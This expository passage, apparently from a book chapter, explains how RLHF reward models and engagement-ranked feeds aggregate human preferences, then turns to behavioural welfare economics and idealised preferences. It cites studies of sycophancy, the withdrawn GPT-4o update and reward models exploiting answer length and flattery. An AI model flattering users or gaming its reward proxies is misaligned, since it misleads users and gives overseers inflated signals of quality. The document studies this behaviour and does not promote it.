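Companies that train chatbots or rank news feeds decide what millions of people will read. Like the planners discussed so far, they rely on people's reactions, which they combine into a score. They then search for whatever scores highest. This search can cover any answer a program can write or any post on a website, whereas a vote usually covers a few fixed options. If most people share a mistake, the search can find the options that benefit most from it.

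### From pairwise choices to one score

A language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text. To turn one into an assistant, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They show raters two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that fits the raters' choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model,

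P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u(a) is the score of answer a. An answer that scores one point more than another should win about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Developers who train a language model on raters' choices between pairs of answers are applying a voting rule, whether or not they mean to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data on every pair, the scores learned from these choices rank answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

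This rule turns a cycle into a ranking, much as the least-squares method does. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C, and 52.5 per cent prefer C to A. The scores again rank A first and C last, and predict that about 55 per cent of raters will prefer A to C, although most of them preferred C. If the three majorities are equal, the answers tie, as they do under least squares.

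The Borda count also ignores how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are too well off to need Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Suppose that information about the grants annoys 80 per cent of users, who lose 1 unit of benefit each, and helps the other 20 per cent, who gain 10 units each. Including it gives users an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but answers that include it lose 80 per cent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefits from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

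"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" treats a rater's irrationality, like her income, as "hidden context", meaning something that affects her choices but is not given to the reward model. If raters' errors are independent, average out to zero and have the same distribution for every answer, the model's scores still rank answers by average benefit. Errors that favour one kind of answer can distort the ranking.

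### How training amplifies a shared bias

Suppose a user says something false, and a model, before training, is equally likely to agree with her or correct her. If 55 per cent of raters prefer the agreeing answer, its score is higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developers optimise, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 1, the model agrees 55 per cent of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer that answer. With β = 10 it agrees 88 per cent of the time, and with β = 20, 98 per cent. Majority rule has a similar effect when each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

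*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training of this kind makes a model agree more often if and only if, among the answers it already tends to write, the agreeing ones have a higher average value of e^(βr) than the correcting ones. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If the model in the example had agreed 1 per cent of the time, β = 10 would raise this to only 7 per cent.

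The harm also depends on what else the score measures. Suppose an answer's score is its true value plus its flattery. The two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. A developer generates 100 answers and picks the one with the highest score. The best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of the score is √2, so the winner scores about 3.5 points above average. Value and flattery each contribute about 1.8 of those points. Choosing on value alone would have gained about 2.5 points of value instead of 1.8.

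If flattery does as much harm as value does good, the net gain is zero, even though the score has risen by 3.5 points. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and searching through more answers does not help.

| Answers to choose from | Rise in score | Net gain if flattery does half as much harm as value does good | Net gain if equal harm | Net gain if twice the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.1 |
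| 100 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 0 | −2.3 |

Adding raters can make the result worse. Suppose that each rater's score also contains a private error with a standard deviation of 1. With one rater, the best-scoring of 100 answers gains about 1.4 points each in value and flattery, because its high score is partly due to lucky errors. Averaging many raters removes the private errors and raises both gains to about 1.8. If each point of flattery does twice as much harm as a point of value does good, the net loss grows from 1.4 to 1.8.

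Even a weak taste for flattery can matter if flattery is easier to produce than value. Suppose that raters give a point of flattery only a fifth of the weight of a point of value, but that answers vary five times as much in flattery as in value. The highest-rated of 100 answers then has 1.8 points more value than the average answer, but about 8.9 points more flattery. This difference in variation is plausible for a language model, which can nearly always add a compliment or another paragraph but cannot always find a better answer.

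### Whether raters reward agreement

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants were consistently sycophantic across four writing tasks. In existing preference data, raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views. Raters sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher.

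But users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. A Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), therefore recorded whether each user's claim deserved agreement. It used an AI grader to analyse 41,783 instances from three datasets. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 92 per cent of 299 test items. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, contains choices by paid crowdworkers. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment samples raters in five countries to study differences in values.

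| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The gap was often largest where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a general preference for flattery among raters is too simple an explanation of sycophancy. They also found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, so some of the problem arises after training. But a small gap in the data may still have a large effect, because optimisation can amplify it.

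Shapira and colleagues tested the amplification more directly. They took factual questions in which the user had hinted at a wrong answer or challenged a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they picked the highest-scoring of several new replies to those questions, agreement with the user rose with the number of replies they picked from, while on the other questions it fell.

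Users may also be bad at noticing sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. According to Fortune (2026), participants rated the two kinds of answer as about equally objective.

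Nobody could check who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. But an experiment with 804 other people found results in the same direction, using invented disputes based on cases where online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. The researchers also tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts by people whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong. In 51 per cent of cases, the models' responses cleared the writer of fault.

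### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of those users' response.

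OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account does not establish how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. But testing whether users like a model is a weak check on training that rewards what users like, because if people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model does better in both. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

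### Longer answers

Training can also exploit the length of answers. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that RLHF relied to a surprising extent on making answers longer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that, in the earlier paper, a reward that depended only on length reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF.

Raters' preference for length can look small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the preferred answers in HH-RLHF average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. Raters may also be right to prefer longer answers if they contain more useful information. In an experiment in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer of two answers was the better one in 99.3 per cent of pairs, though people picked the better one only 66.9 per cent of the time. The researchers then reversed which answer was longer, but still could not separate a bias towards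 length from a preference for quality, because rewriting an answer to a new length can also change its quality.

The obvious repair is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this with a small language model in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Once length was penalised, training shifted to expressing confidence instead. They also surveyed 30 published attempts to repair such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out that one bias had replaced another.

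Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreeing with false claims, set just high enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. They prove that it changes the trained model as little as possible, but have not tested it in full training. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect both false claims and subtle agreement, and the model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

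### Feeds that learn from clicks

Many news feeds rank posts by how likely the user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. This ranking treats engagement as a sign of what people want, but someone may keep scrolling when she would rather stop, just as the worker spends wages she had planned to save.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills whichever bowl is empty. Guests may be glad of more salad but hope that the host will take the potato chips away. The model in the paper gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self. An item is worth v̄ on average to the considered self, who gives up W by not doing something else. After each item, there is a probability q that she still wants more. But each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, who then goes straight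 on to the next one. The expected number of items viewed, T, and the considered self's net benefit, S, are

T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

S = (v̄−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p).

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session she wants, and the second covers the part she regrets. She doesn't visit if S would be negative. With v̄ = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results are as follows.

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
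|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 5/7 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

If the platform can change only p, sessions are longest when the user gets no benefit from them. But better content also lengthens sessions. If p were 0 and q rose to 6/7, she would again view 7 items, with a net benefit of 3.5 instead of 0.5. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell these two cases apart, even if its only goal is its users' welfare.

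### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with stated preferences among 806 US users of Twitter (now X). For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the posts in random order.

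The posts chosen by engagement ranking expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Users were slightly more likely to say that they wanted the posts engagement ranking chose (by 0.06), but they wanted its political posts less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had nevertheless found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site.

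Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's posts by whether she had said she wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and partisan than the engagement feed, and its posts made readers happier. But it was less hostile mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed, and fewer posts came from political opponents. Ranking by stated preferences reduced the bias towards anger, but may have strengthened a bias towards posts that readers agree with.

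The researchers could largely avoid this by breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts, but then the designer's view of what is good for society also affects the ranking. They only simulated these feeds, choosing from about 20 posts per user, half of which engagement ranking had already selected. A platform would have far more posts to choose from, but it rarely has survey answers about them.

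Asking for considered judgements may help less with chatbots. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment rated the sycophantic model highly in a questionnaire after eight rounds of conversation, so their ratings are unlikely to reflect a momentary impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that a user's considered self is right about what is good for her, but a user who has just been flattered may be sincerely mistaken. Advocates of extrapolated volition would ask what she would want if she knew more, but raters cannot report that directly.

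How developers ask for ratings may still matter. The Community Alignment dataset, which was designed to study values, showed almost no overall preference for agreement. But its raters, questions and answers all differed from those in the other datasets, so the wording of the task may not be the reason.

Some developers replace raters with an AI judge that follows written principles, but this can bring back the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges instructed to emphasise values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than when the judges played those values down. The researchers had looked for values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. AI judges also tend to favour longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026),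 a study of AI judges of medical answers, reports that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.3 places in rank on one set of questions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one, and avoiding answers that might score very badly. They tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time, and the best of their cautious versions did so 13 per cent of the time, with only a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. But the method relies on raters choosing inconsistently. If every rater likes flattery to the same degree, their choices are consistent, and a flattering answer gets a high score without being flagged as risky.

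## Repair by keeping only consistent choices

When someone's choices conflict, a planner can rely on the choices that agree and draw no conclusion from the rest. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) turned this idea into a rule under which one option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

"Never" covers every menu that contains both options and every frame in which she might meet them. A frame is a feature of the situation that can affect her choice but that the planner considers irrelevant to how good the result is, such as how a question is worded or when she answers it. The colour of a car is not a frame, because the car has the same colour even if the planner picks it for her.

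### Why the relation has no cycles

Suppose someone unambiguously chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If she were offered all three, she could not choose B because A is available, C because B is available, or A because C is available. She must choose one, so the three comparisons cannot all be unambiguous. The same argument rules out longer cycles.

The person who preferred pension scheme A to B, B to C, and C to A might pick A when all three are on offer. She has then chosen A over C from the full menu and C over A in the paired comparison, so the planner leaves A and C unranked. The planner still ranks A above B and B above C. If she picks B from the full menu instead, the planner leaves A and B unranked, and ranks B above C and C above A. The least-squares method gives every option a score, whereas here the planner drops one link of the cycle, and her choice from the full menu determines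 which.

If nobody knows what the person would pick from the full menu, the proof fails and the cycle remains. A planner who makes a change only when the person would unambiguously choose it can never end up somewhere unambiguously worse. But a planner who also makes changes when there is no verdict could move from A to C, then make two approved changes, from C to B and from B back to A. At £10 per reform, pensioners would again be £30 worse off. To avoid this, the planner has to leave things as they are whenever there is no verdict, which favours whatever policy is already in place.

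Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other relation ranks more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice. They consider someone who picks strawberry jam over any single alternative but buys nothing when the shop has thirty flavours. She may have been overwhelmed, or she may not have wanted jam. Her choices fit both explanations, so the rule counts both strawberry jam and buying nothing as possible best options.

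### Framing and present bias

*Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2023) uses an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman as an illustration. Subjects chose between two programmes for a disease that threatened 600 people. One would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 per cent of subjects chose the certain programme, but only 22 per cent did when the same outcomes were described as deaths. Different people answered the two versions, but if the groups were alike, at least half of them would have changed their choice with the wording. Keeping only consistent choices leaves the planner with no ranking of the two programmes for those people.

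If a person is consistent within each frame, and any menu could appear in any frame, the rule ranks one option above another exactly when she prefers it in every frame.

Present bias leaves much larger gaps. Someone with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 multiplies all future utility by 0.7. Offered 10 units of utility today or x units in 30 years, she would wait for any x above about 14 if she had to commit today. But the rule also covers decisions she makes in stages. If she could take a smaller reward in any year before the last, then with one year to go she would take anything above 0.7x at once. A year earlier, she would foresee this and take anything above 0.49x. By the same reasoning, waiting is worth only 0.7³⁰x to her today, so she would take the 10 unless x were above about 440,000.

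So the planner has no verdict for any x between 14 and 440,000. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement. They suggest that a planner might ignore choices made in stages and keep only those in which the person commits to a whole plan at once. For ordinary budgets, the best plan is then the one she would commit to on the first day.

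### A project with no verdict

Suppose that each person would pay at most £4 for something but would ask at least £10 to give it up. Surveys of public goods often find gaps of this kind. The sums are small, so differences in wealth cannot explain the gap. At a price of £6, each person would keep whichever she started with, the money or the thing. The planner can conclude only that the thing is worth between £4 and £10 to her. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, recommends reporting such a range and accepting the ambiguity.

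The total value is then between £4,000 and £10,000. A project that provides the thing to everyone should go ahead if it costs £3,000 and should not if it costs £12,000. If it costs £6,000, the method does not determine whether it should go ahead. Using the midpoint of the range, £7,000, would justify the project, but nothing in people's choices favours the midpoint over any other figure in the range.

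Bernheim and Rangel's version of the Pareto principle approves a change if everyone would unambiguously choose it. An outcome is a generalised Pareto optimum if no such change is available. No matter how the planner divides the £6,000, somebody pays at least £6, and that person would not unambiguously choose to build the project. Somebody also pays at most £6, and that person would not unambiguously choose to cancel it. Building and not building are therefore both generalised Pareto optima.

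The ordinary Pareto principle also gives no verdict when people disagree, but here a single inconsistent person is enough to prevent one, even if nobody is firmly opposed. Suppose each person independently has a 99 per cent chance of unambiguously choosing a reform and a 1 per cent chance of wavering. The chance that the planner can approve the reform is 90 per cent with ten people, 37 per cent with a hundred and about 0.004 per cent with a thousand. When approval must be unanimous, adding people makes it more likely that someone's inconsistency will block the result, whereas averaging estimates from more people reduces the effect of their individual errors.

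Mandler (2014), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, shows that under a closely related criterion, slight differences between a person's preferences in different frames can make every allocation Pareto optimal. Bernheim and Rangel are less worried because they prove that the generalised optima approach the ordinary ones as inconsistencies shrink to zero. Their proof takes the population as fixed, though, and does not show how small the inconsistencies must be for the planner to get useful advice.

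They also prove that competitive markets produce generalised Pareto optima almost regardless of how customers choose, as long as firms maximise profits and the planner counts every choice. This result is a much weaker defence of markets than it sounds, because the criterion rules out only outcomes that everybody would unambiguously give up.

### How much real choices leave unranked

Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, applied the rule to two sets of real choices. In the first, 102 students chose payment plans from every possible menu, and the choices of 53 per cent revealed cyclic preferences. The second contained ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone, and everyone's purchases revealed cyclic preferences.

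The rule still left few options on each menu, an average of 1.32 for the inconsistent students and 1.31 for the shoppers. This is equivalent to one extra option on about a third of the menus. According to the abstract of an earlier version of *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the rule would give no clear guidance for most hypothetical patterns of demand. Real people are evidently inconsistent in more limited ways than they could be.

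These results are encouraging for advising one person, but the studies did not test whether thousands of people would unambiguously choose the same policy. Even if the rule leaves only a few options, they may still be bad, because someone who makes the same mistake every time chooses without ambiguity. In the grocery data, the researchers could not observe choices from every menu, and the rule's ranking contained a cycle for about 19 per cent of the shoppers.

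The number of unranked pairs also depends on how much data the planner has. Rubinstein and Salant (2011), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioral Datasets*, point out that the ranking typically becomes less complete as data accumulate. A new observation can reveal a conflict between two options but can never remove an existing conflict. Most estimation methods, by contrast, become more precise with more data.

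### Discarding choices shown to be mistakes

The planner can fill some gaps by ignoring choices that rest on a misunderstanding. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Their choice doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car, because they thought the traffic would come from the left. The planner should instead look at how they cross when they are paying attention to the traffic.

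Removing a choice from the evidence either leaves the ranking unchanged or makes it more complete. In the case of the £6,000 project, the verdict depends on which answers the planner discards. If people asked for £10 because they wrongly believed they could never replace the thing, the planner discards those answers, the total value is £4,000, and the project fails. If people instead offered only £4 because they had misunderstood what they were buying, the planner discards those answers, the total value is £10,000, and the project passes.

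It is circular to define mistakes as choices that go against a person's true preferences and then infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim tries to avoid this by separating judgements about outcomes from judgements about how to reach them. In his example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a yellow box because she remembers bananas inside, but it contains pears, and she could have had a red box of apples. Her mistake is about what the boxes contain, so it is a misjudgement of how to get the fruit she prefers. If she knew what was in each box and still took the pears, Bernheim would not call that a mistake, however odd an observer found it.

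On this view, present bias is not necessarily a mistake. Bernheim argues that people may overthink the future and appreciate a pleasure properly only when it arrives. Many economists instead assume that a person's long-term plan reflects what she really wants and that her impatience distorts it. Bernheim wonders whether economists who favour the long-term plan are "successful workaholics" who want everyone to be like them. He makes an exception for addiction, because neurological evidence suggests that drug-related cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward.

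Asking the person whether to trust the plan she made in advance or the choice she will make when tempted does not settle the question. She must answer before the temptation arrives, so her answer is another choice made in advance and has no special authority to decide between the two.

Other economists think this definition of a mistake is too narrow. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, describe a man deciding whether to drink. Alcohol gives him 1 unit of utility and being drunk takes away 2, so he would be better off sober. But when he decides, he treats his state of mind as given. Whether he takes himself to be drunk or sober, a drink adds 1, so he always drinks and ends up at −1.

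The drinker's choices are consistent, so the rule ranks drinking above not drinking. The planner can discard his choices as misinformed if he fails to realise that alcohol will make him drunk. But if he knows this and merely doesn't take it into account when he drinks, it is much less clear that he has misunderstood anything. Bernheim's criterion would require evidence of confusion to discard his choices, whereas Dalton and Ghosal treat the drink as against his interests because he ranks being sober without alcohol above being drunk with it.

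### Inferring welfare from a model of distortion

Rubinstein and Salant instead assume that the person has one stable ranking, which some mental process distorts in different ways on different occasions. The planner proposes a model of this process and looks for rankings that could have produced all of the person's choices under that model.

Suppose someone looks through options a, b and c in alphabetical order and takes the first one that is good enough. If none is, she goes back and takes the best. On Mondays she chooses c whenever it is available, and otherwise a. On Fridays she chooses a whenever it is available, and otherwise c. Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not rank a against c. But on Mondays she passes over a to get to c, so a cannot have been good enough and c must be better. On Fridays she has lower standards and stops at a. The only ranking that fits all her choices is c first,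 then a, then b.

The planner can also reject some models, such as one in which the chooser cannot go back to earlier options. Under that model, she would have to settle for the last option when none was good enough. Her Monday choices show that neither a nor b meets her standard, so she would end up with b from a menu of just those two. She takes a instead, which rules the model out.

A distortion model can even reverse a unanimous ranking. Suppose someone ranks four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and as d, b, a, c on another, putting b above a both times. Suppose also that whenever she reverses two options that are far apart in her true ranking, she reverses everything between them too. Rubinstein and Salant show that her true ranking must then be either c, a, b, d or d, a, b, c, both of which put a above b. If it is c, a, b, d, for example, she swapped the two middle options the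 first time and reversed the whole list the second time.

The conclusion is only as reliable as the model, and two people can agree on how someone chooses but disagree about what is good for her. In another of Bernheim's examples, a person picks the option that scores highest on one measure from those that pass a threshold on another. She might be taking the most noticeable of the options she finds acceptable, or the one she likes best of those she notices. Both readings predict the same choices, but they imply different advice for a planner who can give her anything on the menu.

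Even consistent choices may not reveal what would make a person happier. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, imagines someone who always splits a prize equally to avoid feeling guilty. He might be happier if somebody else gave him the whole prize, since he would then have the money without the guilt. His choices could never reveal this, because choosing the unequal split would make him responsible for it. Bernheim uses the example to argue against trying to infer hidden well-being, and he and Rangel avoid the difficulty by defining welfare in terms of choice. A planner who follows them would split the prize equally, even if the man would have been happier with all of it.

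### Treating one person as several

Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman proposed in 2007 that inconsistent choices are compromises among conflicting preferences that a person holds at the same time. According to Rubinstein and Salant, Green and Hojman work out which sets of preferences could have produced someone's choices, then apply the Pareto principle to those preferences as if they belonged to different people.

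May's students fit this description well, since they may have picked whichever imaginary marriage partner was better in two of three respects. The resulting cycle is Condorcet's paradox within one person, with intelligence, looks and wealth in place of voters. If those three considerations were a student's only preferences, unanimity would rank no pair, because each partner beats each of the others in at least one respect. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would still rank two of the three pairs, once the planner knew whom the student would choose from all three.

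A planner who wanted more verdicts could weight each consideration, but the weights would be hard to justify. For example, counting face and figure separately would give looks twice as many votes. With real voters, the planner at least knows how many there are. Bernheim and Rangel also observe that Green and Hojman's method can depart from standard welfare analysis even when someone's choices are entirely consistent, because a consistent chooser may still have conflicting preferences.

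For choices over time, the usual approach treats the person at each date as a separate self. Nobody can choose what happened in the past, so economists cannot observe what a later self would have wanted an earlier one to do. They often assume that later selves don't care about the past. On that assumption, saving everything for the last day of life counts as Pareto optimal even for someone without present bias, because any earlier spending leaves the last self worse off. Bernheim calls the assumption arbitrary and probably false, since people value their memories.

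### Four axioms that cannot all hold

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev trace the disagreement to four axioms that standard welfare economics takes for granted:

- Normative individualism: one option can be better for a person than another only if she would choose it in some context, and it must be better if she would choose it in every context.
- Choice context-independence: her choices are the same in every context.
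- Normative context-independence: what is better for her is the same in every context.
- Consumer sovereignty: whatever she chooses in a context is better for her in that context.

"Context" here means roughly what Bernheim and Rangel call a frame. If the first two axioms hold, the other two follow, and all four give the same ranking. The second axiom is a claim about behaviour, and it is false for someone who would refuse both to buy something for £6 and to sell it for £6. Consumer sovereignty then implies that the £6 is better for her when she is buying and that the thing is better for her when she is selling. But normative context-independence implies that the same one is better for her in both cases, so a planner has to give up one of these two axioms.

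Different schools give up different ones. Behavioural paternalists, such as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, want to help people choose as they would without their biases. This assumes, controversially, that an unbiased person would be consistent. The economist Robert Sugden would instead protect people's opportunities to get whatever they want at the time. Daniel Kahneman proposed measuring how good people's experiences feel, whatever they choose.

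| Approach | Normative individualism | Normative context-independence | Consumer sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural paternalism | Keeps | Keeps | Rejects |
| Opportunity | Keeps | Rejects | Keeps |
| Experienced utility | Rejects | Keeps | Rejects |

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev are generous in crediting Bernheim and Rangel with keeping all four axioms by restricting the analysis to choices that do not conflict. When choices do conflict, Bernheim and Rangel keep only a weaker principle, that the planner never ranks an option above something the person would choose in its place. Consumer sovereignty would require them to say that the item is better for the seller and the money better for the buyer. In Rubinstein and Salant's example of the four options, even normative individualism fails, because the person always ranks b above a although a is better for her.

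Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would keep normative individualism and use social choice theory to combine the preferences that a person shows in different contexts. If the planner wanted a complete and consistent ranking, Arrow's theorem would apply, with contexts in place of voters, and any rule that met Arrow's other conditions would have to let one context decide the ranking. The planner would then need a reason to trust that context over the others, for example to trust the worker's plan on Monday over her spending on Friday.

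## Repair by idealising people's preferences

To idealise people's preferences, a planner replaces their actual preferences with those they would have if they were informed, consistent and reflective, then aggregates the replacements. This repair is more ambitious than keeping only consistent choices, which leaves the planner with no verdict where a person's choices conflict and preserves any mistake the person makes every time.

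### From true preferences to extrapolated volition

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982), Harsanyi distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true preferences. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. In his view, social utility should depend only on true preferences, and should exclude sadistic, envious and malicious ones even when they are true. But he also holds that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for her. If we say that she wants something bad for her, we must mean that it conflicts with what she wants at a deeper level.

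Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for drug B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. The best treatment is drug A, so that is his informed preference. A harder case is an addict who decides after careful reflection to give up his drug but cannot resist it when the urge comes. Harsanyi treats the reflective decision as the man's real preference, provided that he seems serious about it, for example by seeking medical help. If the man instead concluded that he was better off continuing, Harsanyi would accept that too. In the case of present bias, this rule would favour the worker's plan on Monday over her spending on Friday, a priority Bernheim was unwilling to assume.

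*Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) summarises several other ways philosophers have described the ideal conditions. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts. Peter Railton imagined a fully informed version of a person and asked what this adviser would want the ordinary person to want. In his example, a traveller with an upset stomach longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids. It is useful to ask what the adviser would want for the ordinary person, rather than for herself, because a fully informed person has no use for a guidebook but would want her ordinary self to buy one.

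Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, argues that Harsanyi should have gone further and made happiness the standard. Harsanyi dismissed a neurotic's preference for washing his hands over and over as spurious. Ng says it would be good to cure this man but bad to take away his water, because the cure would make him happier and the lack of water would make him miserable. Ng calls a preference irrational if it departs from the person's own happiness for any reason other than ignorance or concern for others. One young man told Ng that he would not save anything even at interest rates of hundreds of per cent a year. He seems to have understood the question, so information alone would probably not have changed his mind.

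Harsanyi answered theories like Ng's by arguing that people want real success and real affection, even if an illusion would feel the same. A planner who adds up happiness doesn't need people's preferences to be consistent, but she will overrule anyone who knowingly gives up some happiness for an achievement. Ng accepts that following preferences may usually work best in practice.

Ng also describes how aggregation can go wrong even when preferences are perfectly informed. Suppose Ann cares only about her own happiness, while Bob cares about his own plus half of Ann's. Under policy X, Ann's happiness is 2 and Bob's is 7. Under policy Y, Ann's is 6 and Bob's is 2. X produces more happiness, 9 against 8. If the planner adds up preferences instead, Ann's happiness counts one and a half times, so X scores 2 + 8 = 10 and Y scores 6 + 5 = 11. The planner then chooses Y because of Bob's concern for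 Ann, even though Bob prefers X by 8 to 5.

The most far-reaching version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposed goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. This idealisation changes people's characters as well as their beliefs. Yudkowsky allowed that a person's extrapolated wishes might still contradict each other, which he called "muddle", and he wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes were strong, clear and largely in agreement.

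### What information cannot correct

Better information can correct a shared mistake, but it does much less to remove cycles in people's preferences. The coffee drinker already knows how many lumps of sugar are in each cup, and the person choosing a pension has already seen all the figures.

Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) notes that such theories therefore require consistency as a separate condition. To meet it, the planner has to reverse at least one of the three preferences in a cycle. Reversing the preference for pension scheme A over B gives the ranking B, C, A. Reversing B over C gives C, A, B, and reversing C over A gives A, B, C. Any of the three schemes can come first, and consistency gives no reason to choose one ranking over another.

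### Whether one mind could compare every life

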